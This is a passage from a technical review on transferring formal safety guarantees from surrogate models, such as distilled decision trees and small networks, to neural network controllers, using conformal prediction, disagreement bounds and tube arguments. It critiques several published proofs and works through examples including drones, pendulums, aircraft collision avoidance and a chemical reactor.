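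Simulations without failures are weaker evidence than they may seem. Alsmeier and colleagues ran their drone network from 100 random starts, and its deviation never exceeded the permitted 3 newtons. Taken alone, these 100 successes show only that the success rate is at least about 95.5%, at 99% confidence.

### Conformal prediction

Hoeffding's test fixes ε and estimates how often the network stays within it. Conformal prediction works the other way round, fixing the permitted failure rate α and finding a suitable ε. The engineer runs the network from k random starts, gives each run a score equal to its largest deviation, and sorts the scores. The bound is the score with rank

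r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 runs and a failure rate of 5%, 61 × 0.95 is 57.95, so ε is the 58th smallest score.

If a new random start and the 60 earlier ones are drawn independently from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the order. The probability that it does not exceed the 58th smallest of the earlier scores is therefore at least 58/61, or 95.1%. This holds for any network, surrogate and shape of distribution. With fewer than 19 runs, the required rank is higher than the number of runs, so the only valid bound is infinity.

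The 95% is an average over both the new start and the sample used to compute ε. For a particular sample, the true share of starts covered may be lower, which matters to an engineer who computes ε once and relies on it for years. With 60 runs and no ties, that share falls below 95% for about 42% of samples and below 90% for about 5%.

A stronger guarantee gives a confidence level for the particular ε obtained. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses this kind of guarantee to calibrate the prediction errors of a model fitted to data. A simple way to get one is to take the largest score from 90 runs. This covers at least 95% of starts with 99% confidence, because the chance that all 90 runs miss the worst 5% of starts is 0.95⁹⁰, just under 1%.

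### Small surrogates for image-based controllers

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to distilled surrogates. The original networks receive a 64 by 64 pixel camera image and a velocity. The surrogates are networks with two layers of 20 neurons that receive the exact state. The method assumes that training data can be collected in a laboratory where extra sensors or human annotators can match every image to the state that produced it.

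Training aims to give each surrogate a small imitation error and a small Lipschitz constant, the latter because verifiers give tighter results for networks with small constants. When the aims conflict, each training step moves in a direction that reduces the imitation error and leaves the Lipschitz constant roughly unchanged. If a surrogate still imitates poorly in some region, the method divides the region and trains new surrogates for the parts.

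A verifier then computes the surrogate's reachable tube, and Geng and colleagues enlarge it in one of two ways:

- **By trajectory distance.** They start the network and the surrogate from the same state and score the run by the largest distance between their states at any time. The conformal bound on this distance widens the finished tube.
- **By action difference.** They score the run by the largest difference between the two controllers' actions. The verifier adds the conformal bound on this difference to the surrogate's possible actions at every step.

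The paper describes the action difference inconsistently. Its formal definition compares the network's action in the network's state with the surrogate's action in the surrogate's state, while its pseudocode evaluates both controllers in the network's state. The pseudocode is right for this verifier, which tracks how the surrogate's action depends on the state, so the network's action must be close to the surrogate's action in the same state.

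Geng and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum, a car that must climb out of a valley, and cart-pole. They checked only whether the system was in a goal region at the final step. The pendulum's angle, for instance, had to be between 0 and 0.35 radians after 30 steps. They calibrated the bounds separately in 64 regions of the pendulum's starting states, using 60 runs in each.

To measure success, they divided the starting states into small cells, about 40,000 for the pendulum, and simulated ten runs from each. They called a cell truly safe if all ten runs ended in the goal region. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that each method verified. "Several" means four surrogates for the pendulum and cart-pole and ten for the car. The last column shows conformal prediction applied to the network without a surrogate.

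| Task | Action, one surrogate | Action, several | Trajectory, one surrogate | Trajectory, several | Conformal prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 6% | 41% | 47% | 79% | 66% |
| Car in valley | 11% | 27% | 72% | 72% | 47% |
| Cart-pole | 66% | 72% | 72% | 75% | 67% |

Bounding the trajectory distance works better than bounding the action error in every task. With an action bound, the verification must allow for the largest error at every step in the most harmful direction, and these errors accumulate in the tube. The trajectory distance measures how far apart the two systems ended up after feedback had corrected some of the errors. Using several surrogates helps most with action bounds, because one small network cannot imitate the image-based controller closely everywhere.

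The paper concludes that conformal prediction alone verifies a significantly smaller region than the methods with surrogates, but the table supports this only for some versions of those methods. Conformal prediction alone verified a larger region in six of the twelve combinations of task and surrogate method. For the pendulum, only trajectory distance with four surrogates verified a larger region than conformal prediction alone.

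Geng and colleagues also tested images that do not match the states exactly, by adding random noise to the pendulum's state before generating each image. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the share verified by trajectory distance with four surrogates fell from 79% to 53%. Almost every verified cell was still truly safe, so the noise made the method more conservative rather than less reliable.

### One random start or the whole tube

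The guarantee in the paper's main theorem is stronger than conformal prediction can support. Under the theorem, with probability at least 1 − α, the enlarged tube contains the network's entire reachable tube, which means every run from every starting state in the set. Conformal prediction only shows that, with that probability, the enlarged tube contains the run from one fresh random starting state.

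The proof in the appendix begins with the correct claim about a new starting state drawn at random. The next step is to infer that if the bound on the trajectory difference holds with the stated confidence from any start, it holds with that confidence for the set of all trajectories. This does not follow, because a 95% chance of covering each random start does not imply a 95% chance of covering all starts at once.

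Suppose that in some region the network copies the surrogate exactly from 97% of starts and crashes from the other 3%. In about 73% of samples of 60 runs, at most two runs crash. The 58th smallest score is then zero, so the enlarged tube is just the surrogate's tube and contains none of the crashes. A fresh random start is still covered about 98% of the time, which satisfies the conformal prediction guarantee. But the tube covers every start in only about 27% of samples, far below the 95% in the theorem.

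Even some of the calibration runs usually have scores above the bound. If no two scores are equal, two of the 60 runs do. The enlarged tube may still contain those runs, because it includes a margin around every state the surrogate can reach, but conformal prediction does not guarantee this.

Dividing the starting states into regions creates another gap. The full tube is correct only if the bounds for all the regions hold together, but the appendix uses the probability that at least one of them holds. If 64 independent bounds each hold with probability 95%, the probability that they all hold is below 4%. For one random start, the gap does not matter because only the bound for its region has to hold.

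In the experiments, seven of the twelve combinations included an unsafe verified cell. Fewer than one would be expected to if there were at least a 95% chance that every verified cell is safe, as the paper's final theorem states. For the car, with one surrogate and trajectory distance, nearly 4% of the verified cells contained a start from which the network missed its goal. These results are compatible with the weaker claim about a random start, which the first half of the proof does support.

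Later work does not always distinguish the two claims. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calibrates its bounds on randomly drawn starts but appears to apply the resulting probability to "any fixed" start, which average coverage does not justify.

No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019), Barber, Candès and colleagues distinguish average coverage over a population from coverage for a given individual, and discuss compromises between them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a theorem that if a method guarantees 95% coverage at every point for every distribution, then wherever single points have probability zero, its prediction set must include any given value at least 95% of the time. For a deviation bound, this means ε is infinite at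 least 95% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument.

The network may deviate too far from the surrogate in an area so small that no sample is likely to hit it. Sampling can exclude this only with a further assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant, and the engineer must then bound the deviation with certainty after all. A practical compromise is to calibrate each region separately, as Geng and colleagues do, so that the failure rate is at most 5% in each region and not just on average over all of them.

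### Bounds that vary over time or state

A single bound for the whole run has to be as large as the deviation at its worst moment. Computing a separate conformal bound for each time step avoids this, but it requires many more runs because the permitted failure rate is divided among the steps. Over 90 steps, a total failure rate of 5% leaves about 0.056% for each step, and a finite bound then requires at least 1,799 runs. Another method needs fewer runs because it gives each run a single score. It weights the errors differently at each time step, so the bound can still be wide when errors are usually large and narrow when they are usually small.

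Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) let the bound depend on the state instead, in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They study errors in a network that estimates the state from sensor data, but the same calculation would work for the deviation between two controllers. They divide the states into regions and score each run by its largest error within each region. Since one run may pass through several regions, they choose failure rates for the regions that add up to the total failure rate allowed. Their theorem correctly claims that one random run stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 95%.

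On the car in the valley, using seven regions reduced the total width of the reachable sets over 90 steps to 4.360, compared with 5.508 for the best time-varying bound. But verification took 256 hours instead of 48, because the verifier has to split a set that crosses a region boundary into several cases. The improvement was much smaller for a model racing car, where the total area fell from 2.469 to 2.456 square metres. State-dependent bounds are most useful when errors are concentrated in a few places. For a distilled surrogate, these would be the states where it imitates the network badly.

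### When the starting states change

Every guarantee of this kind depends on the distribution of starting states. Hertneck and colleagues sampled uniformly, but a real reactor may nearly always start from the same few conditions. If its starts are spread evenly over one tenth of the tested set, all the bad starts could lie in that tenth, and the guarantee falls from 99% to 90%. If they are confined to one hundredth of the set, every start could be bad, and the guarantee falls to zero.

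For other changes, a general formula uses the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that a shift of total variation ρ lowers conformal coverage by at most ρ, so a 95% guarantee becomes 85% if ρ is 0.1. This bound can be much too pessimistic. If starts are confined to one tenth of the reactor's set, ρ is 0.9 and the formula reduces the original 99% guarantee to 9%, although the direct argument gives 90%.

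Unlike the theorems on invariant sets, a guarantee from sampled runs covers only the kinds of disturbance present in those runs, and disturbances can change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns that safety guarantees may fail when conditions such as traffic density or road visibility differ from those in the data.

Robust conformal prediction allows for distribution shift by using a larger bound. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) does this for whole trajectories, assuming a known limit on the shift. In practice that limit is hard to justify. In the case studies of *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), the measured shift was always far above the limit, even for new data from the original conditions, and coverage missed its 90% target in nearly all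 cases.

Another option is to use sampling only where a failure would be tolerable. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) guarantees that the modelled system respects its constraints whatever the network proposes. It uses Hoeffding's inequality only to estimate how often the controller uses the network's proposals and how much performance it loses. If the starting states change, those estimates may be wrong, but the safety guarantee still holds for every starting state the theorem covers.

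## Decision trees and discrete actions

The decision trees that VIPER and many later methods produce are easy to verify because each leaf covers a box of states and assigns it a single action. The same property makes the theorems on invariant sets and tubes hard to apply to trees. If actions are continuous, the tree's action is constant on each leaf while the network's varies, so some deviation is unavoidable. If actions are discrete, the deviation is either zero or the full difference between two actions, so ε cannot be small unless the two controllers agree everywhere.

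### How many leaves a small deviation requires

Suppose the network's action is a single number that ranges from m to M over the states in one leaf. The tree returns a constant c there, so the largest deviation is the greater of M − c and c − m. This is smallest when c is halfway between m and M, where it equals (M − m)/2. So ε is at least half the network's variation across any leaf, however well the engineer trains the tree.

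A Lipschitz constant shows how many leaves are enough. Let L be the network's constant in the infinity norm, and let every leaf be a cube with side s. All states in a leaf are within s/2 of its centre. If the tree uses the network's action at the centre, the deviation is at most L·s/2, so a side of 2ε/L is small enough. A cube of states with side D and n state variables then needs

(L·D / 2ε)ⁿ

leaves, after rounding up the number along each side. With L = 3.5, D = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, there are 14 leaves along each side. With four state variables, that makes 14⁴ = 38,416 leaves, and halving ε multiplies the number by 16. If L is a Euclidean constant, like the limit of 3.5 in the reactor example, a leaf's corners count as twice as far from its centre, so the tree needs 28⁴ = 614,656 leaves.

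A network that hardly reacts to some of the state variables needs fewer leaves, because each leaf can be long in those directions. For other networks, no axis-aligned tree can do better than the formula. One example is a network that multiplies the average of four state variables by 3.5. Its output varies across a box by 3.5 times the box's average side length. Among boxes with the same average side length, the cube has the largest volume, so the tree needs at least 38,416 leaves. But this network is linear, so a surrogate with a linear formula on each leaf would need only one leaf.

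Trees make the deviation easier to bound. Since the tree's output is constant on each leaf, the engineer only needs the range of the network's outputs over a box, which tools such as α,β-CROWN compute.

### The tree's coarseness counts twice

The plant is again x⁺ = 1.2x + u, with safe set |x| ≤ 1 and the network u = −0.7x. A tree divides the safe set into k equal leaves and, throughout each leaf, applies the action the network would take at the midpoint. The tree's action differs from the network's by at most 0.7/k, and the difference is largest at the ends of each leaf.

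With two leaves, the tree applies −0.35 to positive states and 0.35 to negative ones. Its worst next state is 0.85, from x = 1, so the tree keeps the system safe. The network also keeps it safe, since its closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x. But the proof does not transfer, because the network's action can differ from the tree's by up to 0.35, and adding this to 0.85 gives 1.2. With three leaves, the total falls to 0.967 and the proof transfers.

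| Leaves | Tree's worst next state | Deviation bound | Total | Tree safe | Proof transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | no | no |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.2 | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.233 | 0.967 | yes | yes |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.64 | yes | yes |

The transfer argument includes the error from the tree's coarseness twice. At x = 1, the tree's corrective action is weaker than the network's, so the next state under the tree is 0.5 + ε instead of 0.5. The argument then adds another ε in case the network's action is weaker than the tree's, although at x = 1 it is stronger.

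In general, suppose the network's own closed loop would stay safe under any action error up to m. The tree is then safe if it deviates from the network by at most m, but its proof covers the network only if the deviation is at most m/2. By the leaf formula, halving the deviation multiplies the number of leaves by about 2ⁿ. Bounding the deviation separately for each leaf does not help the two-leaf tree, because both leaves have the same deviation. The tube argument that compares the controllers at the tree's state can handle the tree's jumps, but it also adds ε to the tree's next state.

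### When the actions are discrete

In cart-pole, the controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force F, so the network's push differs from the surrogate's by either 0 or 2F in any state. A deviation bound below 2F requires the two controllers to agree in every state. A tolerance of 2F means that the surrogate would stay safe even if any of its pushes were reversed, so every possible controller would be safe. Neither condition is realistic, so the engineer has to ask where or how often the controllers disagree.

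The disagreement set is the set of states in which the surrogate and the network choose different actions. If the surrogate's reachable tube does not intersect this set, the proof transfers to the network without an error tolerance. Both controllers choose the same action in the starting state, so under the same disturbance they reach the same next state, where they again choose the same action, and so on.

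In practice, the tube usually touches the disagreement set. A tree that tests one variable at a time approximates the network's slanted decision boundaries with steps, which leaves thin regions of disagreement along them. A controller that balances a pole with only two possible pushes has to keep switching between them, so the system's state constantly crosses these boundaries.

The proof can still transfer if both actions are safe wherever the controllers disagree. Suppose the scalar plant accepts only the actions 0.5 and −0.5. The network applies −0.5 when x is above 0 and 0.5 otherwise, while the tree makes the same switch at 0.1. Between 0 and 0.1 their actions differ by 1, which exceeds the tree's tolerance of 0.3. But from these states the tree moves the system to at most 0.62 and the network to no lower than −0.5, so both actions keep it well inside the safe set.

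Where the controllers disagree matters much more here than how often they do. When |x| is at most 0.416, even a push away from the centre keeps the state within the interval, so the controllers could disagree on over 40% of the safe set without danger. But if the network pushed outwards only between 0.998 and 1, which is 0.1% of the safe set, it would take the state to about 1.7. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards. They construct a task of T steps in which a policy that differs from its teacher in only about one step in T gets no reward, while another that differs in a fixed share of its steps gets almost the maximum.

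### From disagreement rates to safety

Percentage agreement is nevertheless easy to measure, and Farooq and Iqbal state a safety bound based on it. Let p̂ be the probability that the tree causes an accident in a run of H steps, and let ε now stand for the share of states in which the network disagrees with the tree. The network's accident probability is then at most

p̂ + H·ε.

The derivation starts both controllers in the same state with the same random disturbances. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so the network can cause an accident only if the tree does too or if the controllers disagree at some step. The probability of at least one disagreement is at most the sum of the per-step disagreement probabilities, which is H times their average.

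The average must be taken over the states that one of the two controllers visits in its own runs, weighting every time step equally. Either controller works because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. A rate measured on an evenly spaced grid of states, or on runs with different starting positions, does not support the bound. Farooq and Iqbal place their simulated drones uniformly at random and warn that their results do not cover starts in which the drones are clustered or close to the boundary.

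Farooq and Iqbal report 97.9% agreement, so ε is 0.021 and the bound H·ε over 200 steps is 4.2. They call this bound "vacuous", since no probability can exceed 1. The 97.9% also applies to a single drone, while the runs stay identical only as long as all five drones agree with their trees. The disagreement rate for the whole team could therefore be five times as high, which would raise the bound to 21.

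A more careful count of disagreements would not help. Even for a single drone, 98.6% of runs would contain at least one disagreement if disagreements were independent from step to step.

Farooq and Iqbal want a collision probability of at most 1%. Their verified model already accounts for 0.3%, which leaves 0.7% for 200 steps, or 0.0035% per step. The required agreement is therefore about 99.997% for the whole team, or about 99.9993% for each drone. The team figure means 600 times fewer disagreements than with a tree of about 1,800 leaves, which reaches 97.9% agreement. Increasing the number of leaves to about 4,200 raises agreement only to 98.3%.

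Establishing such a rate would also take more data. The held-out set contains 20,000 cases. Even if they were independent and the tree matched the network in all of them, we could conclude only that the disagreement rate is below 0.023%, at 99% confidence, and that bound is more than six times too high.

In simulation, the networks behave much better than the bound suggests, and not only on the collision rates given earlier:

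| Event | Tree model | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation always kept | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The three safety results differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the networks do better than the tree model in every row. A possible explanation for the small differences is that only 7% of the disagreements occur within two grid cells of another drone. Counting only these would reduce the single-drone bound to about 0.3, still 30 times the threshold. That bound would also be invalid, because a disagreement far from other drones can send a drone along a different path that later ends in a collision.

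For teams of seven drones, Farooq and Iqbal add up the collision probabilities of all 21 pairs and get 0.41%. They then allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points in total. This raises the sum to as much as 2.09%, so they are wrong to conclude that it stays well below the 1% threshold. The same allowance for the ten pairs in a team of five would give 1.1%, also above the threshold.

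The allowance is probably much too large. It is almost twice the highest collision probability estimated for any pair, 0.042%. It also seems to come from a test in which using half the data changed the result for the whole team by 0.08 percentage points. Simulation with seven drones gave a collision probability of 0.38%, so the team probably meets the threshold, but the worst-case calculation does not prove it.

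The verified model allows for some disagreement between the tree and the network. At each leaf, it takes the tree's action with a probability estimated from held-out data, 94% on average, and otherwise picks another action at random. But if a deterministic network makes the wrong choice in some dangerous state, it makes that choice every time. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their model is conservative. They suggest replacing the estimated probabilities with confidence intervals and taking the worst case, which they expect would raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

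### Allowing every action the network might take

A stricter approach assumes the worst action the network could choose. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, divide the states into boxes called cells and use a neural network verifier to find every action the network might choose in each cell. The result is in effect a decision tree whose leaves contain sets of actions. The network's action always belongs to the set for its cell, so a proof that holds for every action in each set also covers the network, without needing a bound on how far the network deviates from the surrogate. Verified control envelopes rely on the same principle.

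This does not help in the earlier example with continuous actions. With two cells, the network's action for states between 0 and 1 can be anything from −0.7 to 0. The worst case is x = 1 with an action of 0, which gives 1.2, the same total as for the two-leaf tree. The loss comes from the division into cells, not from the tree's choice of actions. With discrete actions, a cell that lies entirely on one side of the network's decision boundaries has only one possible action, so the method loses nothing there.

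To find suitable cells, the algorithm starts with a single cell and repeatedly splits any cell that has several possible actions, until the cells reach a minimum size. Before calling the verifier on a cell, it evaluates the network at the cell's corners. If the actions there differ, it splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only along the dimensions in which neighbouring corners differ. For the full aircraft example below, the algorithm took 11 minutes, compared with an estimated four and a half hours for a uniform grid.

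Katz and colleagues tested the method on networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The networks choose from nine advisories based on four continuous inputs and the previous advisory. In the random plant model, for example, the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time after an alert. The algorithm works backwards in time to compute an upper bound on the probability of a near collision from each cell. It takes the worst possible action and, for each random outcome, the worst cell the aircraft could reach.

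They first fixed the other aircraft's descent rate at 90 feet per second and computed the highest bound for any state 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet horizontally:

| Rule for splitting cells | Cells | Time (s) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several possible actions | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Also if the risks of possible next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
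| Also if the risks of possible actions differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

The first bound is vacuous even though the algorithm has split the cells along the network's decision boundaries. Most of the looseness comes from assuming that every state in a cell moves to the worst cell within reach. Refining the action sets further brings only a small improvement, from 0.0305 to 0.0268.

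With all four inputs free to vary, the algorithm ran for about ten days on nine processor cores and proved a bound of 0.0605. The bound applies to the network itself, without a surrogate. But the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method does not work for a controller that takes camera images as input.

### Overriding the network where it disagrees

Another option is to remove the disagreements at run time. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified aircraft collision avoidance systems. The trusted controller is a large lookup table, and networks imitate it to save memory. After training, the researchers compare the networks with the table at every grid point and store the correct answer wherever a network is wrong. In flight, the combined system uses the stored answer if there is one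 and the network otherwise.

For the horizontal system, the networks are right at 99.65% of grid points, and the stored corrections take up 1.54 mebibytes. For the vertical system, they are right at 97.77%, but the grid is much larger, with about 36 million points. The corrections take up 221.40 mebibytes, while the networks need only 1.44 mebibytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the whole vertical system to about 20 mebibytes.

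The combined system matches the table at every grid point. Between grid points, it rounds the state to the nearest grid point, whereas the original table interpolates. A safety proof for the rounded table therefore covers the combined system, but a proof for the interpolated table does not. Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier design from 2021 that used verifiers to check 304,000 boxes of continuous states. It stored an answer for each box where the verifiers could not confirm that the networks agreed with the table. The networks agreed with the table in about 95 to 96% of cases.

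If a distilled decision tree overrides the network every time they disagree, the resulting controller always takes the tree's action, and the network adds nothing. The engineer should therefore override the network only where its action would invalidate the safety proof. The guarantee then covers the network with these overrides, but not the network alone.

An engineer who is free to change the controller could run the tree instead of the network. König and colleagues do this and use the verifier's counterexamples to train the tree further. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. For the car in the valley, with continuous actions, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. However, Katz and colleagues cite earlier work on aircraft collision avoidance in which networks performed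 better than decision trees and needed much less storage.

### Translating the network exactly into a tree

An engineer who wants to keep the network unchanged can instead use an exact translation, like the one by Chang and colleagues mentioned earlier. Such translations exist for networks with rectified linear units. Once we know which neurons are on, the network is a linear function of the state. The tree therefore tests whether each neuron's input is positive, one neuron at a time, layer by layer. Given the results of the earlier tests, that input is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. If the actions are discrete, the tree then finds the largest of the network's outputs.

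Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one hidden neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁). The network's three outputs are 0.001, 0 and the neuron's value, and it picks the action with the largest output. If x₁ is zero or negative, the neuron outputs 0 and the network picks action 1. If x₁ is positive, the network picks action 3 when x₁ is above 0.001 and action 1 otherwise. A tree with two tests and three leaves reproduces the network's choice for every input.

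The drawback is that the tree can be exponentially larger than the network. In the translation method of *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023), a network with n neurons becomes a tree of depth n, with one path for each on/off pattern of its neurons. There are up to 2ⁿ patterns, or more than a million for 20 neurons. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) also reports that its exact trees grow exponentially with the network. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that a related type of network needs only M neurons to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

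Most patterns never occur. With two state variables, a layer of 32 neurons divides the plane along at most 32 lines, which create at most 529 regions, compared with about 4.3 billion conceivable patterns. With four state variables, the maximum is 41,449 regions. Chang and colleagues use linear programs to detect and leave out branches that no state can reach. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers, the size of the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers. But the exponent in their bound is the number of inputs times the number of layers, so the tree can still be enormous for a deep network with many inputs.

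Even when a tree matches the network exactly, the closed loop is still hard to verify. Chang and colleagues tried to verify the whole horizon in a single calculation for the mountain-car task, using a network with one hidden neuron and its three-leaf tree. Within the limit of 60,000 seconds, the solver could handle at most 38 steps for the network and 64 for the tree. For cart-pole, it could not get past ten steps with any of the controllers. The exact splitting into boxes that König and colleagues use for ordinary trees doesn't work here either, because the tree's tests combine several variables.

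Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, save time by building only the branches whose patterns occur in the training data. In their tests, the running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5. Each branch matches the network in every state with its pattern, including states outside the data. But the tree has no branch for patterns that don't occur in the data, and a trajectory may reach a state with such a pattern.

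Leaving out regions is acceptable when the goal is to explain the network's decisions on known data, as it is for Monke and colleagues, but a safety proof has to cover them. Since the algorithm can add branches later, an engineer could add one each time the reachable tube enters a region without one. The resulting proof would cover the network exactly, and the tree would contain only the patterns that the closed loop might encounter. But the verifier would then be working through the linear pieces of the network itself, and the tree would only organise the cases.

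## How loose bounds empty the guarantee

A transferred guarantee can be formally correct and still exclude nothing. For example, Farooq and Iqbal computed an upper bound of 4.2 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The problem is harder to notice in the theorems on invariant sets and tubes, which may apply only to an empty set of starting states, or only to a network more accurate than anyone can train. This usually happens because the proof combines several bounds that each overstate the danger somewhat, and the overstatements multiply.

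### Checks to run before training

The tube argument covers no states if the tightened safe set is empty. When the safe set is a box, this happens when the tube's radius exceeds half the shortest side. An engineer who plans for a deviation of ε can calculate the radius from the plant's Lipschitz constants and the number of steps before training the network. A guarantee that covers only a few states is not much more useful than one that covers none. For example, with one surrogate and an action bound, Geng and colleagues verified only 6% of the pendulum's truly safe cells.

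The invariance argument gives no guarantee if no robust invariant set fits inside the safe set. For a linear closed loop, the engineer computes the minimal invariant set for the planned ε and checks whether it fits. For a nonlinear predictive controller, each plan must end in a terminal region around the target, where a backup controller can take over. An action error shifts the end of the next plan, so the engineer instead checks whether the backup controller can still return the state to that region.

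Alsmeier and colleagues turn this into a condition on ε. Let V be the cost function that defines the terminal region as V ≤ α_v, and suppose the backup controller brings every state with V ≤ α into that region in one step. If L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, L_x is the plant's Lipschitz constant in the state and N is the number of steps in a plan, the condition is

L_u · ε ≤ (α − α_v) / (L_V · L_xᴺ⁻¹).

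When L_x is above 1, the permitted error shrinks exponentially as the plans get longer.

The tolerance may also be positive but smaller than any deviation that training can achieve. A pilot network trained on a small dataset gives a rough estimate of the error ε_D to expect at the samples. If ε_D is above the tolerance, a larger dataset alone is unlikely to help. If it is below, the covering formula gives the permitted distance δ between a state and its nearest sample. Covering a region of width R with n state variables then takes roughly (R/δ)ⁿ samples. For a decision tree, the leaf formula serves the same purpose.

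### A drone that loses a third of its range

In the drone example of Alsmeier and colleagues, the altitude may vary by 60 metres and the vertical velocity by 50 metres per second. The predictive controller plans 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds, and allows for thrust errors of up to 3 newtons. With L_x = 1.05, the tube formula gives a radius of 9.41 after 29 steps, which removes 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. The radius passes 25, half the velocity range, at step 46, so a plan a little over one and a half times as long would leave the tightened set empty.

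The drone's equations are simple enough to show how much of this loss is real. If we ignore the tiny air resistance, we can calculate the largest effect of the same errors in several ways:

| How the errors are propagated | Altitude error (m) | Velocity error (m/s) | Share of the two ranges lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, L_x = 1.05 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 31%, 37% |
| Ball, L_x = 1.025 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21%, 25% |
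| Altitude and velocity separately, no feedback | 3.1 | 4.4 | 10%, 18% |
| Altitude and velocity separately, with feedback | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2%, 4% |

The second row corrects the Lipschitz constant from 1.05, which applies to the infinity norm, to about 1.025, the value for the Euclidean norm that the paper uses. The extra 2.5% per step makes the final radius about 50% larger. The third row replaces the ball with the errors that thrust can cause. The last row uses the linear feedback that corresponds to the paper's cost function. Its figures hold for any number of steps, but the feedback describes the controller only near the target, where the thrust stays within its limits.

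Using a single ε for all states loosens the bound further. In the 100 simulated runs, the network's deviation averaged 0.19 newtons and never exceeded 1.35, less than half the allowance of 3. No single step in the calculation is off by more than a factor of about six, but together the steps make the published altitude margin about 20 times what a 3-newton error could cause with feedback, and more than 40 times what the largest observed error could cause.

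The drone design also seems to fail the check on the terminal region, V ≤ 100. The paper's cost function solves the Riccati equation, a standard equation in linear control theory, and so determines the backup controller. In the worst direction, that controller reduces V by only 11% per step, so α can be at most about 112. Even if we compute L_V only on the small terminal region, the condition permits a thrust error of about 0.3 newtons, a tenth of the planned 3 newtons.

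Shortening the plans is not enough, since even a one-step plan would permit only 1.3 newtons. A larger terminal region would tolerate more, but to reach 3 newtons it would have to extend to 38 metres, which is 13 metres above the target altitude and beyond the tightened limit of 30.6 metres at the end of a plan. The drone may still be safe, and all 100 runs respected the constraints, but the theorem does not cover the design as printed.

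### A tolerance of 10⁻⁴¹

The most extreme published figure comes from Hertneck and colleagues' two-variable reactor example. They compare their controller with an earlier design from *Approximate Model Predictive Control Laws for Constrained Nonlinear Discrete-Time Systems* (Pin, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2013), which also keeps its guarantees when a neural network or a lookup table replaces the predictive controller. On the reactor, the earlier design would tolerate an action error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, compared with 0.0051 for their own. No network can meet the smaller limit, because double-precision arithmetic alone introduces rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ for actions of size 1.

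The difference comes from how the two designs propagate errors along a 180-step plan. The earlier design uses the plant's Lipschitz constant and ignores feedback. We can estimate the effect from the reactor's equations, which show that one step can magnify a difference between two states by a factor of about 1.30 in the corner of the safe set where the reaction is fastest. Over 180 steps, this factor grows to about 5 × 10²⁰, and the errors from all the steps add up to about 1.6 × 10²¹ times the effect of one error. To keep that total below the reactor's margin of 0.2, the action error must be below about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. This estimate accounts for roughly half of the 41 orders of magnitude, and the rest presumably comes from other terms in the earlier analysis.

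Hertneck and colleagues instead assume a feedback law that shrinks the effect of an error by about 0.4% per step. Even this small reduction limits the sum. After 180 steps the errors add up to 125 times the effect of one error, and the total never exceeds 230 times, however long the plan. Converting between their distance measure and ordinary distance adds another factor of four. In the thesis behind the paper, Hertneck and colleagues report that the tightened limits would keep 51.7% of their original size even for infinitely long plans.

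The tolerance of 0.0051 is itself probably too high. Hertneck and colleagues report a disturbance term of 2.938 × 10⁻⁶ for their terminal region, below the limit of 3.185 × 10⁻⁶, but their formula gives that value only if one omits a factor of two from its larger term. With the factor included, the disturbance term is about 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the check fails. The check would pass with a tolerance of about 0.0028. The network might well meet this, since its error was below 10⁻⁴ at most of the training points they examined, but they would have to repeat the statistical test with the smaller tolerance.

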